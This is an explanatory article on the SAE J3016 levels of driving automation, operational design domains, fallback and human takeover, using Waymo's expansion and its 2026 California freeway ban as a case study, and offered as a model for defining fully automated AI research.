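# The SAE levels of driving automation as a model for defining fully automated AI research

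## How the SAE standard divides driving between person and machine

The SAE levels of driving automation are a six-step scale, numbered 0 to 5, that describes how a car's automated features and the person using them share the work of driving. The top step, Level 5, is called "full driving automation". SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, defines the levels in a document known as J3016. Its current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to propose similar scales for the research that produces new AI systems.

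People describe both cars and AI research as "fully automated", or predict that they soon will be. The phrase means little unless they also say which work the machine does, under which conditions, and who steps in when it fails. For example, an AI company could announce that its research is fully automated when its models write all of the code but people still pick the experiments. It could make the same announcement in a quite different situation, where its models do everything for small experiments but people take over whenever a large training run goes wrong.

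AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building better AI systems, from writing code and running experiments to choosing research directions and approving expensive training runs. Unlike the products of most other jobs, the systems it produces may be able to do the work themselves. If AI systems build better AI systems, and those take over more of the building, progress could speed up a great deal, or only a little if a few remaining human steps or a shortage of chips hold it back. Forecasters want a definition of full automation so that they can check whether dated predictions were right. Several AI companies have safety policies that require stricter precautions once their models reach a stated ability to do AI research, so they need to know when that has happened. Lawmakers also need a definition if they want a rule to take effect when research becomes automated.

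### The part of driving that the standard covers

J3016 starts by narrowing the job. Driving in the everyday sense includes deciding to visit a relative on Sunday, and no level covers that decision. What the levels divide up is the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks:

1. Steering.
2. Speeding up and slowing down.
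3. Monitoring the surroundings, which includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response to them.
4. Carrying out that response.
5. Planning manoeuvres.
6. Making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

The third and fourth items together are called "object and event detection and response", or watching and responding. Much of the scale depends on this pair. In an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, described it as the hard part of the engineering. She said engineers could already automate steering and speed, but could not yet completely automate watching and responding. Her colleagues tried to show the pair in the public chart of the levels, but gave up because it was hard to draw.

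The list draws on an older division of driving into three layers, which SAE International takes from a 1985 paper by the researcher J. A. Michon. The strategic layer is trip planning, which covers whether, when and where to go, by what means and along which route. The tactical layer covers tasks during the trip, such as deciding to overtake, choosing a suitable speed and checking the mirrors. The operational layer consists of split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration, which a practised driver makes without thinking. On the list, steering and speed control are operational subtasks, planning manoeuvres and signalling are tactical, and watching and responding is partly operational and partly tactical.

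The dynamic driving task includes the tactical and operational layers of driving but not the strategic one, so even a Level 5 car goes where somebody sends it. Software can do some strategic work too. In a ride-hailing fleet, it may choose the timing, the route and even the destination. SAE International treats these choices as serving purposes set by a human dispatcher or a dispatching organisation, and they do not affect the level of automation. Excluding strategy matters little in driving, where picking a destination is a small part of the effort, but deciding what to work on may be a large part of the effort in research.

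J3016 also limits its scale to systems that do their share of the driving on a "sustained" basis, continuing from one event on the road to the next. This excludes automatic emergency braking, anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, which act only for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. Ordinary cruise control can run for hours, but it holds a set speed and does not respond to other vehicles, so a car using only that is still at Level 0.

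### Conditions and failures

Three more terms describe where a system works and what happens when it cannot continue. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a driving feature is designed to work, such as road type, place, weather, time of day and traffic. *Fallback* is the response when a failure stops the system from doing its part or the vehicle leaves its domain. Either a person resumes driving or brings the vehicle to a safe stop, or the system stops it safely itself. A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

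A domain can be very small. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. All three conditions must hold at once, and together they make up a single domain. Each feature has only one domain, however many conditions define it.

A driverless car can perform the fallback itself. If its driving system develops a fault in a city centre, it might turn on its hazard lights, move to the side of the road, park and call for assistance. Those actions are the fallback, and the parked car is in a minimal risk condition. If a person had been ready to take the wheel and the car had still been drivable, the fallback could have been for that person to keep driving without stopping.

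SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and a system can have the first without the second. For example, a system that handles dense motorway traffic may not be able to respond safely when one of its radar sensors fails. To be used on the road, such a system needs a person who can take over, so the scale includes a level for this arrangement.

### Five questions and six levels

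Five questions fix the level of a feature:

1. Does the system control either steering or speed on a sustained basis?
2. Does it control both at the same time?
3. Does it also do all of the watching and responding?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does a limited domain restrict it?

The first "no" among the first four questions determines the level. A system that controls neither steering nor speed is at Level 0. One that controls only one of the two is at Level 1, and one that controls both but cannot do all of the watching and responding is at Level 2. One that does all of the driving but relies on a person for fallback is at Level 3. If the answer to all four questions is "yes", the system is at Level 4 if its domain is limited and at Level 5 if it is not. The table follows the summary in J3016, and its last column gives the role of a person in the driver's seat while the feature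 is on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
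| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

The biggest break in the table comes between Levels 2 and 3. Systems at Levels 1 and 2 detect some things, such as lane markings or the car ahead, but the driver has to watch for events they cannot recognise or handle. A Level 2 feature may steer and keep its distance for an hour without error, but the person behind the wheel is still driving the whole time. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, states that "if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". From Level 3 upward, the system does the whole dynamic driving task while it is on, and J3016 reserves the term "automated driving system" for hardware and software that can do this.

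Levels 3 and 4 differ only in who handles the fallback. At Level 3, a "fallback-ready user" need not watch the road but must take over when the system alerts them. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when the road has a clear shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because a person must take over when there isn't one. A Level 4 system must always be able to handle the fallback without such a person. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain, but some other limits remain, including conditions in which a human couldn't drive either.

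The SAE levels are categories, and SAE International warns against reading them as scores. Level 4 need not be better or technically more advanced than Level 3, and manufacturers need not introduce the levels in order. There are no fractional levels, such as Level 2.5, because they would make it unclear which tasks belong to the driver and which to the system. A feature's level depends on the roles its manufacturer designed it for, regardless of how a driver uses it. If a driver stops watching the road while a Level 1 feature controls the speed, the driver is negligent, but the feature is still Level 1.

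Except at Levels 0 and 5, an accurate description of a feature has to include both its level and its operational design domain, a pair that SAE International calls a "usage specification". A feature that parks cars in one garage and a feature that carries passengers across a city can both be at Level 4, although the second is much harder to build.

### One trip, several levels

One car can operate at several levels, depending on which feature is in use. A commuter's car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, and a Level 4 feature for valet parking. SAE International gives a similar example.

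A commuter leaves home with the car's driving automation switched off. This is Level 0, and the commuter does all of the driving. On the motorway, the commuter turns on adaptive cruise control. The system now accelerates and brakes, while the commuter steers and watches both the traffic and the system. If the system lets the gap to the car ahead shrink in a bend, the commuter has to notice and brake.

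Some miles later the traffic slows to a crawl. The Level 3 feature's domain is motorway jams, so the commuter switches it on and becomes a fallback-ready user. The system now does the whole dynamic driving task, and the commuter may look away from the road but may not fall asleep. When the car reaches the scene of a crash, which the system cannot handle, the system issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds, until the commuter takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage. This completes the fallback without the car having to stop. If the jam had cleared instead, the system would have made the same request, because free-flowing traffic is outside its domain.

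The commuter drives the rest of the way to the office at Level 0, gets out at the garage entrance and sends the car off to find a space. The valet feature does the driving and would also perform the fallback. If one of its computing modules fails on the ramp, the system can switch to a spare and bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help. The standard calls someone who sends out a vehicle in this way a "dispatcher", rather than a driver or passenger.

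The commuter's car has operated at Levels 0, 1, 3 and 4 in a single morning, so the car itself has no single level. Levels apply to features, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use. SAE International classes this car as a "conventional vehicle" because a person must drive it for part of every trip. It also advises against phrases such as "automated vehicle" because they imply that the vehicle is automated rather than the driving. The distinction between feature and vehicle hardly matters in one case, when a manufacturer builds a vehicle to run without a driver on every trip, since both then have the same level. An AI company whose staff use models for many kinds of task, with more supervision for some than for others, is more like the commuter's car.

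### From the German levels to the 2021 edition

SAE International set up its committee on automated driving in 2011. Wendling recalled in Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means* that the need for shared definitions was obvious at once, because engineers, legislators and regulators were using terms that were vague or wrong. "Self-driving", for instance, could describe a car with nobody on board or one that did some of the driving, some of the time, with a driver in the seat.

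A German group had worked out much of this division before J3016. The Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had asked lawyers and engineers how automation would fit with German traffic law, and its report *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* distinguished partial, high and full automation as three degrees beyond driver assistance. The law required drivers to pay constant attention and be able to take control at any time. Partial automation met both requirements, but any degree that let the driver stop concentrating on the traffic did not. J3016 has its sharpest break at the same place, between Levels 2 and 3.

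SAE International largely adopted the German levels, adding supporting terms such as "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition". It also added a sixth level at the top, Level 5, and changed the names to make room for it. What the German group had called "full automation" became "high driving automation", and SAE used "full" for Level 5, which the German scheme did not describe. The two expert groups therefore defined "full automation" differently, although they worked on the same machines within a few years of each other.

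The first edition of J3016 came out in January 2014. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar on the committee, announced it in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* as a 12-page report with the six levels at its centre. It used the term "driving modes" rather than "operational design domain". Later editions dropped "driving modes" as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that a domain includes. The September 2016 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), grew to 30 pages. Another revision followed in June 2018, and the April 2021 edition has 41 pages.

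In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten years of the standard. In their account, it began as a common technical vocabulary, and later editions focused more on human roles, then on vehicle fleets and the centres that assist them remotely.

SAE produced the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The two bodies had formed a working group in 2018, partly to rid the text of North American jargon. The new edition distinguished Levels 3 and 4 more clearly and defined two kinds of remote help. Wendling, in the interview with SAE International, counted remote help among the hardest problems the group had faced. Wendling's example is a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. Someone in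 an operations centre can help in two ways that would look the same to a bystander. If that person steers the car past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car's system is at Level 3. If the person sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the system is at Level 4.

Wendling told SAE International that J3016 is a convention and "could be other than it is", but that it is comprehensive and coherent, and that even its critics need its vocabulary to argue against it. The standard is voluntary and sets no safety requirements, so a feature that falls short of Level 4 does not violate it and is not necessarily unsafe.

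No newer edition of J3016 had appeared by the autumn of 2026. The ISO version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the same technical content under the number 22736 and is still in its first edition. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The entry gives the planned document the number ISO/SAE CD TS 22736, in which "CD" stands for committee draft, and lists no changes to the levels.

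## What the standard counts as full automation, and within what limits

People often call a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat "fully automated". Under J3016, a robotaxi that can drive only within one city is not. It is at Level 4, "high driving automation", however well it drives there. SAE International considers almost exactly this case, a driverless vehicle for low-speed trips inside a geofenced city centre, and says that calling it "fully automated" is incorrect and should be avoided. (A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that the vehicle does not cross.)

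Levels 4 and 5 give the system the same role and differ only in the operational design domain. A Level 5 system has no such domain, so it must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car.

SAE distinguishes Level 5 from Level 4 because the difference matters to people who cannot drive. A blind person can take a robotaxi across the city, but not to a village outside its service area, where a neighbour with a licence can drive. Only a Level 5 car would let the blind person make every trip the neighbour can.

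### Role and conditions

SAE International begins its case for the levels by noting that driving automation varies independently in the work the machine does and the conditions in which it does it. It illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. One version might work only at high speeds, another only at low speeds and a third at all speeds, but the driver must still steer and keep watching with each of them. Conversely, three features for the same stretch of motorway could be at Levels 2, 3 and 4, depending on what they leave to the person.

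Someone about to use a driving feature needs to know both its level, which determines what they will have to do, and the conditions in which that level applies. Ranking features by level alone would put a garage parking feature equal with a city robotaxi, and ranking them by conditions alone would put a cruise control that worked on every road in the country above both.

*Driving Automation Definitions* describes the level and domain together as a developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do. This is the best argument for the usage specification. Unlike "self-driving," which is too vague to be false, "Level 4, on this campus, in daylight" can be tested by checking whether the shuttle copes with rain or gets stranded.

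The promise is only useful if the car can detect the limits of its domain. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether conditions suit the feature. Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor the limits themselves while driving, and must not start outside them. The limits are not always sharp. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines comes to a short stretch where they are hard to see. It briefly relies on a digital map and the car ahead, and keeps driving. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the system asks the person to take over. Only the longer gap counted as leaving the domain, and the system had to determine that itself.

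### The limits that Level 5 keeps

J3016 describes Level 5 as "unconditional", but the document also contains several limits on what that word means:

1. Level 5 applies only to roads open to the public, including car parks and private campuses that admit the public. A car that cannot cross a field loses nothing.
2. It applies to one region of the world.
3. It covers only the conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage in an ordinary car. In a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice, a Level 5 car may pull over and wait.
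4. Legal and business limits do not count against it. A car that can drive on every road in the United States, but cannot enter Canada or Mexico because of their laws or because its maker sees no profit there, can still be at Level 5.
5. Somebody else decides where the car goes and when.
6. A single road that defeats the car does not automatically reduce it to Level 4, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do.

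One of SAE's examples suggests a further limit. It describes a Level 5 vehicle that can operate on all *mapped* roads in the United States that a human driver could navigate, so the vehicle might not be able to use a new road until the map includes it.

SAE International says it makes these allowances because the requirement to drive anywhere a person can, read literally, might be impossible to meet. Most of them are mild. The important one is the comparison with a human driver, which makes "full" automation mean roughly the ability to drive in any conditions a person could handle. Without that comparison, "all conditions" would include some in which no car could move.

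Level 5 is defined by where the car can drive itself, and the definition leaves out how well it drives. A Level 5 car that crashed more often than the average human driver would be a bad product, and regulators would probably keep it off the road, but it would still be Level 5.

The allowance for business limits is the loosest of the six. A system limited by a national border is an easy case of Level 5, but SAE also notes that manufacturers may set the domain of a Level 3 or 4 system for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management. Suppose a company's cars could drive anywhere in the United States, but the company runs them in only ten cities because rural rides lose money. The border example suggests that the cars are Level 5, while the note suggests that they are Level 4 with a commercially chosen domain. J3016 does not settle which is right. An outsider would also struggle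 to tell this company from one whose cars could not cope with country roads but which cited revenue as the reason.

### The definition in terms of sets

J3016 gives its definitions in words. Restating them with two sets makes it easier to see what they require. Call a road, together with its weather, light and traffic at some moment, a "situation". Then:

- *H* is the set of on-road situations, in the system's region, that a typically skilled driver could manage in an ordinary car.
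- *D* is the set of situations for which the manufacturer designed the system.

A Level 4 or Level 5 system performs the full role, meaning the dynamic driving task and the fallback, throughout *D*. The system is at Level 5 if *D* contains all of *H* (*H* ⊆ *D*), and at Level 4 if some situations in *H* lie outside *D*.

*D* can also extend beyond *H*. A car with good radar might drive safely through fog too thick for any person, but this does not raise its level. If the same car cannot handle snow that people drive through every winter, it is still at Level 4, because superhuman ability in one condition does not make up for a gap in another.

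The restatement also shows how much Level 4 includes. A manufacturer can expand its system's domain from one car park to a city and then to most of a continent, and the system will still be at Level 4. It reaches Level 5 only when *D* includes all of *H*. The boundary of *H* is vague. Typical drivers in Minnesota can handle winter roads that typical drivers in Florida can't, so the amount of snow a Level 5 car must handle depends on which drivers count as typical.

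Taken strictly, a single road the system couldn't manage would break the condition *H* ⊆ *D*. SAE avoids this because *D* contains the situations the designers meant the system to handle, even if it sometimes fails in them. Evidence that the system works throughout *D* has to come from elsewhere, such as its driving record. The allowance for legal and business limits also needs a separate set, containing the situations in which a company actually offers its cars. That set can be much smaller than *D* without affecting Level 5, which depends on *D*.

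### Two axes in one scale

SAE International could have used separate scales for role and domain, which are independent, but it says that it combined them "for simplicity". The role changes at each step from Level 0 to Level 4. Only the domain changes from Level 4 to Level 5, since a passenger does none of the driving at either level.

The standard treats the domain briefly because domains vary in too many ways to rank with a short list of numbers, while roles are few and easy to list. The following table separates role and domain again for systems that do all of the driving.

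| Role of the system | Small, simple domain | Large, difficult domain | Everything a typical driver can manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives, with a person as the fallback | Level 3 (motorway traffic jams) | Level 3 (open roads, mixed traffic, bad weather) | No level of its own |
| Drives and performs the fallback | Level 4 (airport shuttle) | Level 4 (robotaxi across a city) | Level 5 |

SAE uses the airport shuttle to show why the levels should not be read as a ranking. Driverless shuttles have carried passengers between terminals for decades. They follow a fixed course, barriers keep everything else out, and the weather hardly matters. They are at Level 4 because nobody on board has to drive or take over. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and in bad weather has a lower level but needs far more capable technology.

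The empty cell in the top row is even stranger. A car that could drive on every road in the country, in any weather that people drive in, but needed a person to take over once a year would fit there. Although it would be a major engineering achievement, J3016 would put it at Level 3, the same level as a feature that follows the car ahead in a traffic jam, and one level below the shuttle.

The standard warns against reading the levels as scores, but people can easily miss this when they see only the number quoted. A scale for AI research that combined role and conditions in the same way would have the same weakness, because it would rank complete automation of one small, tidy task above supervised work on a hard one.

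### How companies write down a domain

J3016 gives examples of the conditions that a domain may include, but no template for specifying them. The British Standards Institution published one in 2020 (PAS 1883), and ISO published another in 2023 (ISO 34503). Both sort the attributes of a domain under three headings. "Scenery" covers the fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions and roadworks. "Environmental conditions" includes weather and light. "Dynamic elements" covers other traffic and the vehicle's own motion.

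A short example shows why a checklist helps. SAE International describes a driverless lorry that collects parts at a seaport and takes them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in daytime only. Sorted under the three headings, its domain looks like this:

- Scenery: the geofenced port and the named roads on the route.
- Environmental conditions: daylight.
- Dynamic elements: nothing stated.

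The description gives no maximum speed and does not mention rain or heavy traffic, or cover what happens if a crew digs up one of the named roads. These omissions do no harm because SAE meant only to illustrate a definition, but a developer writing a real specification would have to supply these details.

California law defines a domain much as J3016 does. A manufacturer must identify its domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a manufacturer that wants to cover a larger area must apply again and wait for approval.

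The table uses these public filings to show how much domains differ among three companies that develop driverless cars. The entries for WeRide and Zoox come from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, an older list of test permits, so their current domains may be larger. The entries for Waymo come from its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) and describe the domain that the DMV approved for public service in November 2025.

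| | WeRide | Zoox | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | San Jose and Santa Clara | Foster City and part of San Francisco | Mapped areas of Northern and Southern California |
| Time | Daytime | Day and night | Day and night |
| Weather | Clear, cloudy or light rain | Clear, light rain and fog | All, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Speed | Up to 50 mph | Up to 40 or 45 mph, depending on the city | All speed limits |

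The table omits Waymo's entry for roads, which covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways. The company also reserves the right to limit its cars to part of the domain, for instance by keeping them off certain roads at certain hours. Waymo states that if a car encounters conditions outside its limits, the system can bring it to a minimal risk condition.

### Waymo's growth and its retreat from freeways

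Waymo's cars are at Level 4 because they do all of the driving and perform the fallback within a stated domain. They have stayed at that level since the company's first deployment permit in September 2021, even as the domain grew from part of one metropolitan area to much of urban California. According to the California DMV, the first permit covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024 and San José in March 2025, then approved further areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025.

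The service also grew. In January 2026, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week across four states. By November, the figure was over half a million, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo's safety record is good. By the company's count, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so these totals include miles driven by earlier versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that these changes make such totals hard to interpret.

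An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, supports this. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The study covered roughly 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, though the cars were at Level 4 in all three cities. San Francisco's streets may be harder for the cars, or its human drivers may have a different crash rate, but in either case a safety figure from one part of a domain is a poor guide to another part.

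In its January filing, Waymo described its published comparison with human drivers as one for surface streets. The company had begun offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025.

Within months, several Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway work zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that in some cases the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards, and in others it had failed to recognise the work zone. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026, issued a recall, and gradually resumed them from late July.

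The fixes did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

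The order applied only in California, but Waymo withdrew from freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, says the company operates in 13 areas, and Potter says 15. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

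Waymo then announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), both recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the second concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

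### What a retreat does to a claim of automation

Waymo's cars remain at Level 4 after the ban. They still do all of the driving on city streets, and under J3016 a failure in performance does not automatically change a level. But the company lost part of its domain. On 10 November it offered Level 4 driving on freeways in five areas, and that was no longer true a week later.

The level therefore did not reflect the expansion of 2021 to 2025 or the retreat of 2026, although these were the most important changes in what the cars could do for a passenger. Following progress in automation requires following the domain, and a claim about a domain needs to give a date and specify which domain it means. Freeways were in the domain that Waymo designed for and that the DMV had approved. After the ban, they were no longer in the domain that the DMV allowed in California, or in the one that Waymo offered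 anywhere.

J3016 allows us to say either that the cars that drove into the work zones left their domain or that they failed inside it, because developers can include roadworks in a domain or exclude them. In one of SAE International's examples, a feature works only on roads that are not under construction. In another, a Level 4 vehicle meets unexpected roadworks within its domain, stops, and gets a new path from a person at a remote centre. Waymo's statement for California includes freeways but does not mention roadworks.

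Whether the work zone was inside or outside the domain, the car had to recognise where it was, and it failed to. It should have brought itself to a safe stop if the zone was outside the domain, or noticed the closure and kept out if the zone was inside. A domain protects people only if the system can tell when it has reached the edge. This may also explain why the DMV barred Waymo from all freeways. A ban covering only work zones would have relied on the cars to recognise them, which is what had failed, whereas a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway.

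Flooded roads raise the same difficulty. Roads & Bridges notes that Waymo had issued a recall in May 2026 after its cars drove into them. Even a Level 5 car need not be able to drive through flooding or other impossible conditions, but it must detect them and stop.

A smaller domain does not remove every weakness that a failure exposes. Police officers also direct traffic by hand on city streets, where Waymo's cars still carry passengers, so the recall over hand signals applies there too.

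A company that called its car Level 5 might argue that a ban like California's fell under the allowance for legal limits and so did not count against the car. SAE's explanation of the allowance should rule out this argument. The allowance covers restrictions that do not result from the technology's own limitations, but the DMV acted because the cars kept driving into closed lanes. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

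### Whether anyone offers Level 5

Even before the ban, Waymo's written domain fell short of Level 5 in only two ways. The cars stay within mapped service areas, and they do not drive without a person when snow or ice widely covers the road. Drivers in much of the United States manage both country roads and winter. The written domain otherwise closely matched Level 5, covering every speed limit, every hour and nearly every kind of road. The events on Route 101 are a reason not to judge a system's abilities by the breadth of its written domain.

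Waymo is less careful in describing its vehicles than in stating their domain. It tells the state that "fully autonomous" vehicles provide its service. SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. Reimer objected to the word for the same reason, since remote staff can step in when a Waymo car has a problem. He told Sataua, "It is highly automated," which is close to the standard's name for Level 4.

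California is the centre of American driverless-car testing and deployment, and a paper from the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit there. On that evidence, no company offers a Level 5 car to the public in California, and it would be surprising if one did anywhere else.

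## The person who takes over when the system reaches its limits

Every automated driving system on the road has limits, such as the edge of a mapped area, heavy snow or a broken sensor. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in who responds when the system reaches those limits. This difference determines whether a car needs somebody awake behind the wheel, and what the staff in a robotaxi company's control room may have to do.

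### A takeover, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 feature is driving along a motorway when a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer reliably detect objects ahead. SAE International uses this case as an example. The takeover goes like this:

1. The system detects the fault. In other cases it detects that it is about to leave its domain, for instance because a traffic jam is clearing.
2. It issues a request to intervene.
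3. It slows down but keeps driving for at least several seconds, so that the person has time to look up and take the wheel.
4. The person becomes the driver and either carries on or, if the car cannot continue, brings it to a minimal risk condition, perhaps on the hard shoulder.

The user can also take over without a request from the system. A Level 3 system must hand over control whenever the user asks, because the user may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system may delay the handover until the car is through a tight bend.

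If the user ignores the request to take over, the car may use a "failure mitigation strategy", which brings it to a controlled stop in its lane and turns on the hazard lights. J3016 does not require this strategy. It treats it as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system, so having one does not raise a feature's level. Stopping in a motorway lane is safer than continuing with nobody driving, but the traffic behind still has to avoid the car.

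### Ready without watching

The fallback-ready user must be "receptive", which is different from monitoring. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they were not watching it. Similarly, a Level 3 user can read a book and still respond to a request to intervene. A driver using Level 1 cruise control must watch the road and the system rather than wait for an alert.

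Receptivity also covers some failures that trigger no alert. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and take over. But the user doesn't need to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror, because the system can drive without it.

A user who falls asleep is no longer receptive but is still the fallback-ready user by definition, just as a negligent driver is still the driver. Otherwise, a car would change level whenever someone nodded off. This means that a "Level 3" classification is not evidence that anyone is ready to take over. That evidence has to come from something else, such as a camera that checks whether the user's eyes are open.

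### Whether people can stay ready

Critics of Level 3 doubt that people can do this job well. Much of their case goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which mainly concerned operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. Operators who seldom control the plant get worse at it, but they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. They also need time to find out what the plant has been doing. One of the ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

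Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This is a bigger problem for Level 2, where the driver must watch the road throughout, than for Level 3, where the driver can rely on an alarm instead. Her points about skill and context still apply to Level 3, because a driver alerted by an alarm still has to find out whether, for example, a lorry is coming up in the next lane.

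Driving simulator experiments give some idea of how long a takeover takes. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control on a motorway when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had been monitoring the system and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26.

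A driver who takes over from the automation has to check the surroundings as well as take the wheel. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018), in *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*, also recorded where drivers looked. Most of the heavily distracted drivers had switched the automation off within about 8 seconds, but they took some 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and their speed. They therefore drove for several seconds without having checked what was around them, the gap in context that Bainbridge described.

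*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them down. The effect of practice supports the critics' case, because people in an experiment expect something to happen and may get several attempts in an hour, whereas a commuter might go for months without a request and then get one at a bad moment.

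Defenders of Level 3 reply that designers can make the person's job easier by limiting the feature to slow traffic on motorways, giving long warnings and checking that the user is awake. The manufacturer can also accept liability for crashes while the system is driving, which gives it a reason to be careful about all three. Mercedes-Benz said it would do this for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 feature.

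UN Regulation 157 turns much of this reply into rules. The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted it in 2020 for "automated lane keeping systems". It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment in 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h. The regulation's name for a request to intervene is a "transition demand", and its main rules for one are as follows:

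- When the system knows in advance that it will have to stop driving, for instance at a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before that point if nobody responds.
- The alert must become more intense within 4 seconds.
- If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally slows it to a stop. This may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once.
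- The system must keep checking that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or deliberate movements of the head or body. If it finds too few of them, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds without a response it issues a transition demand.

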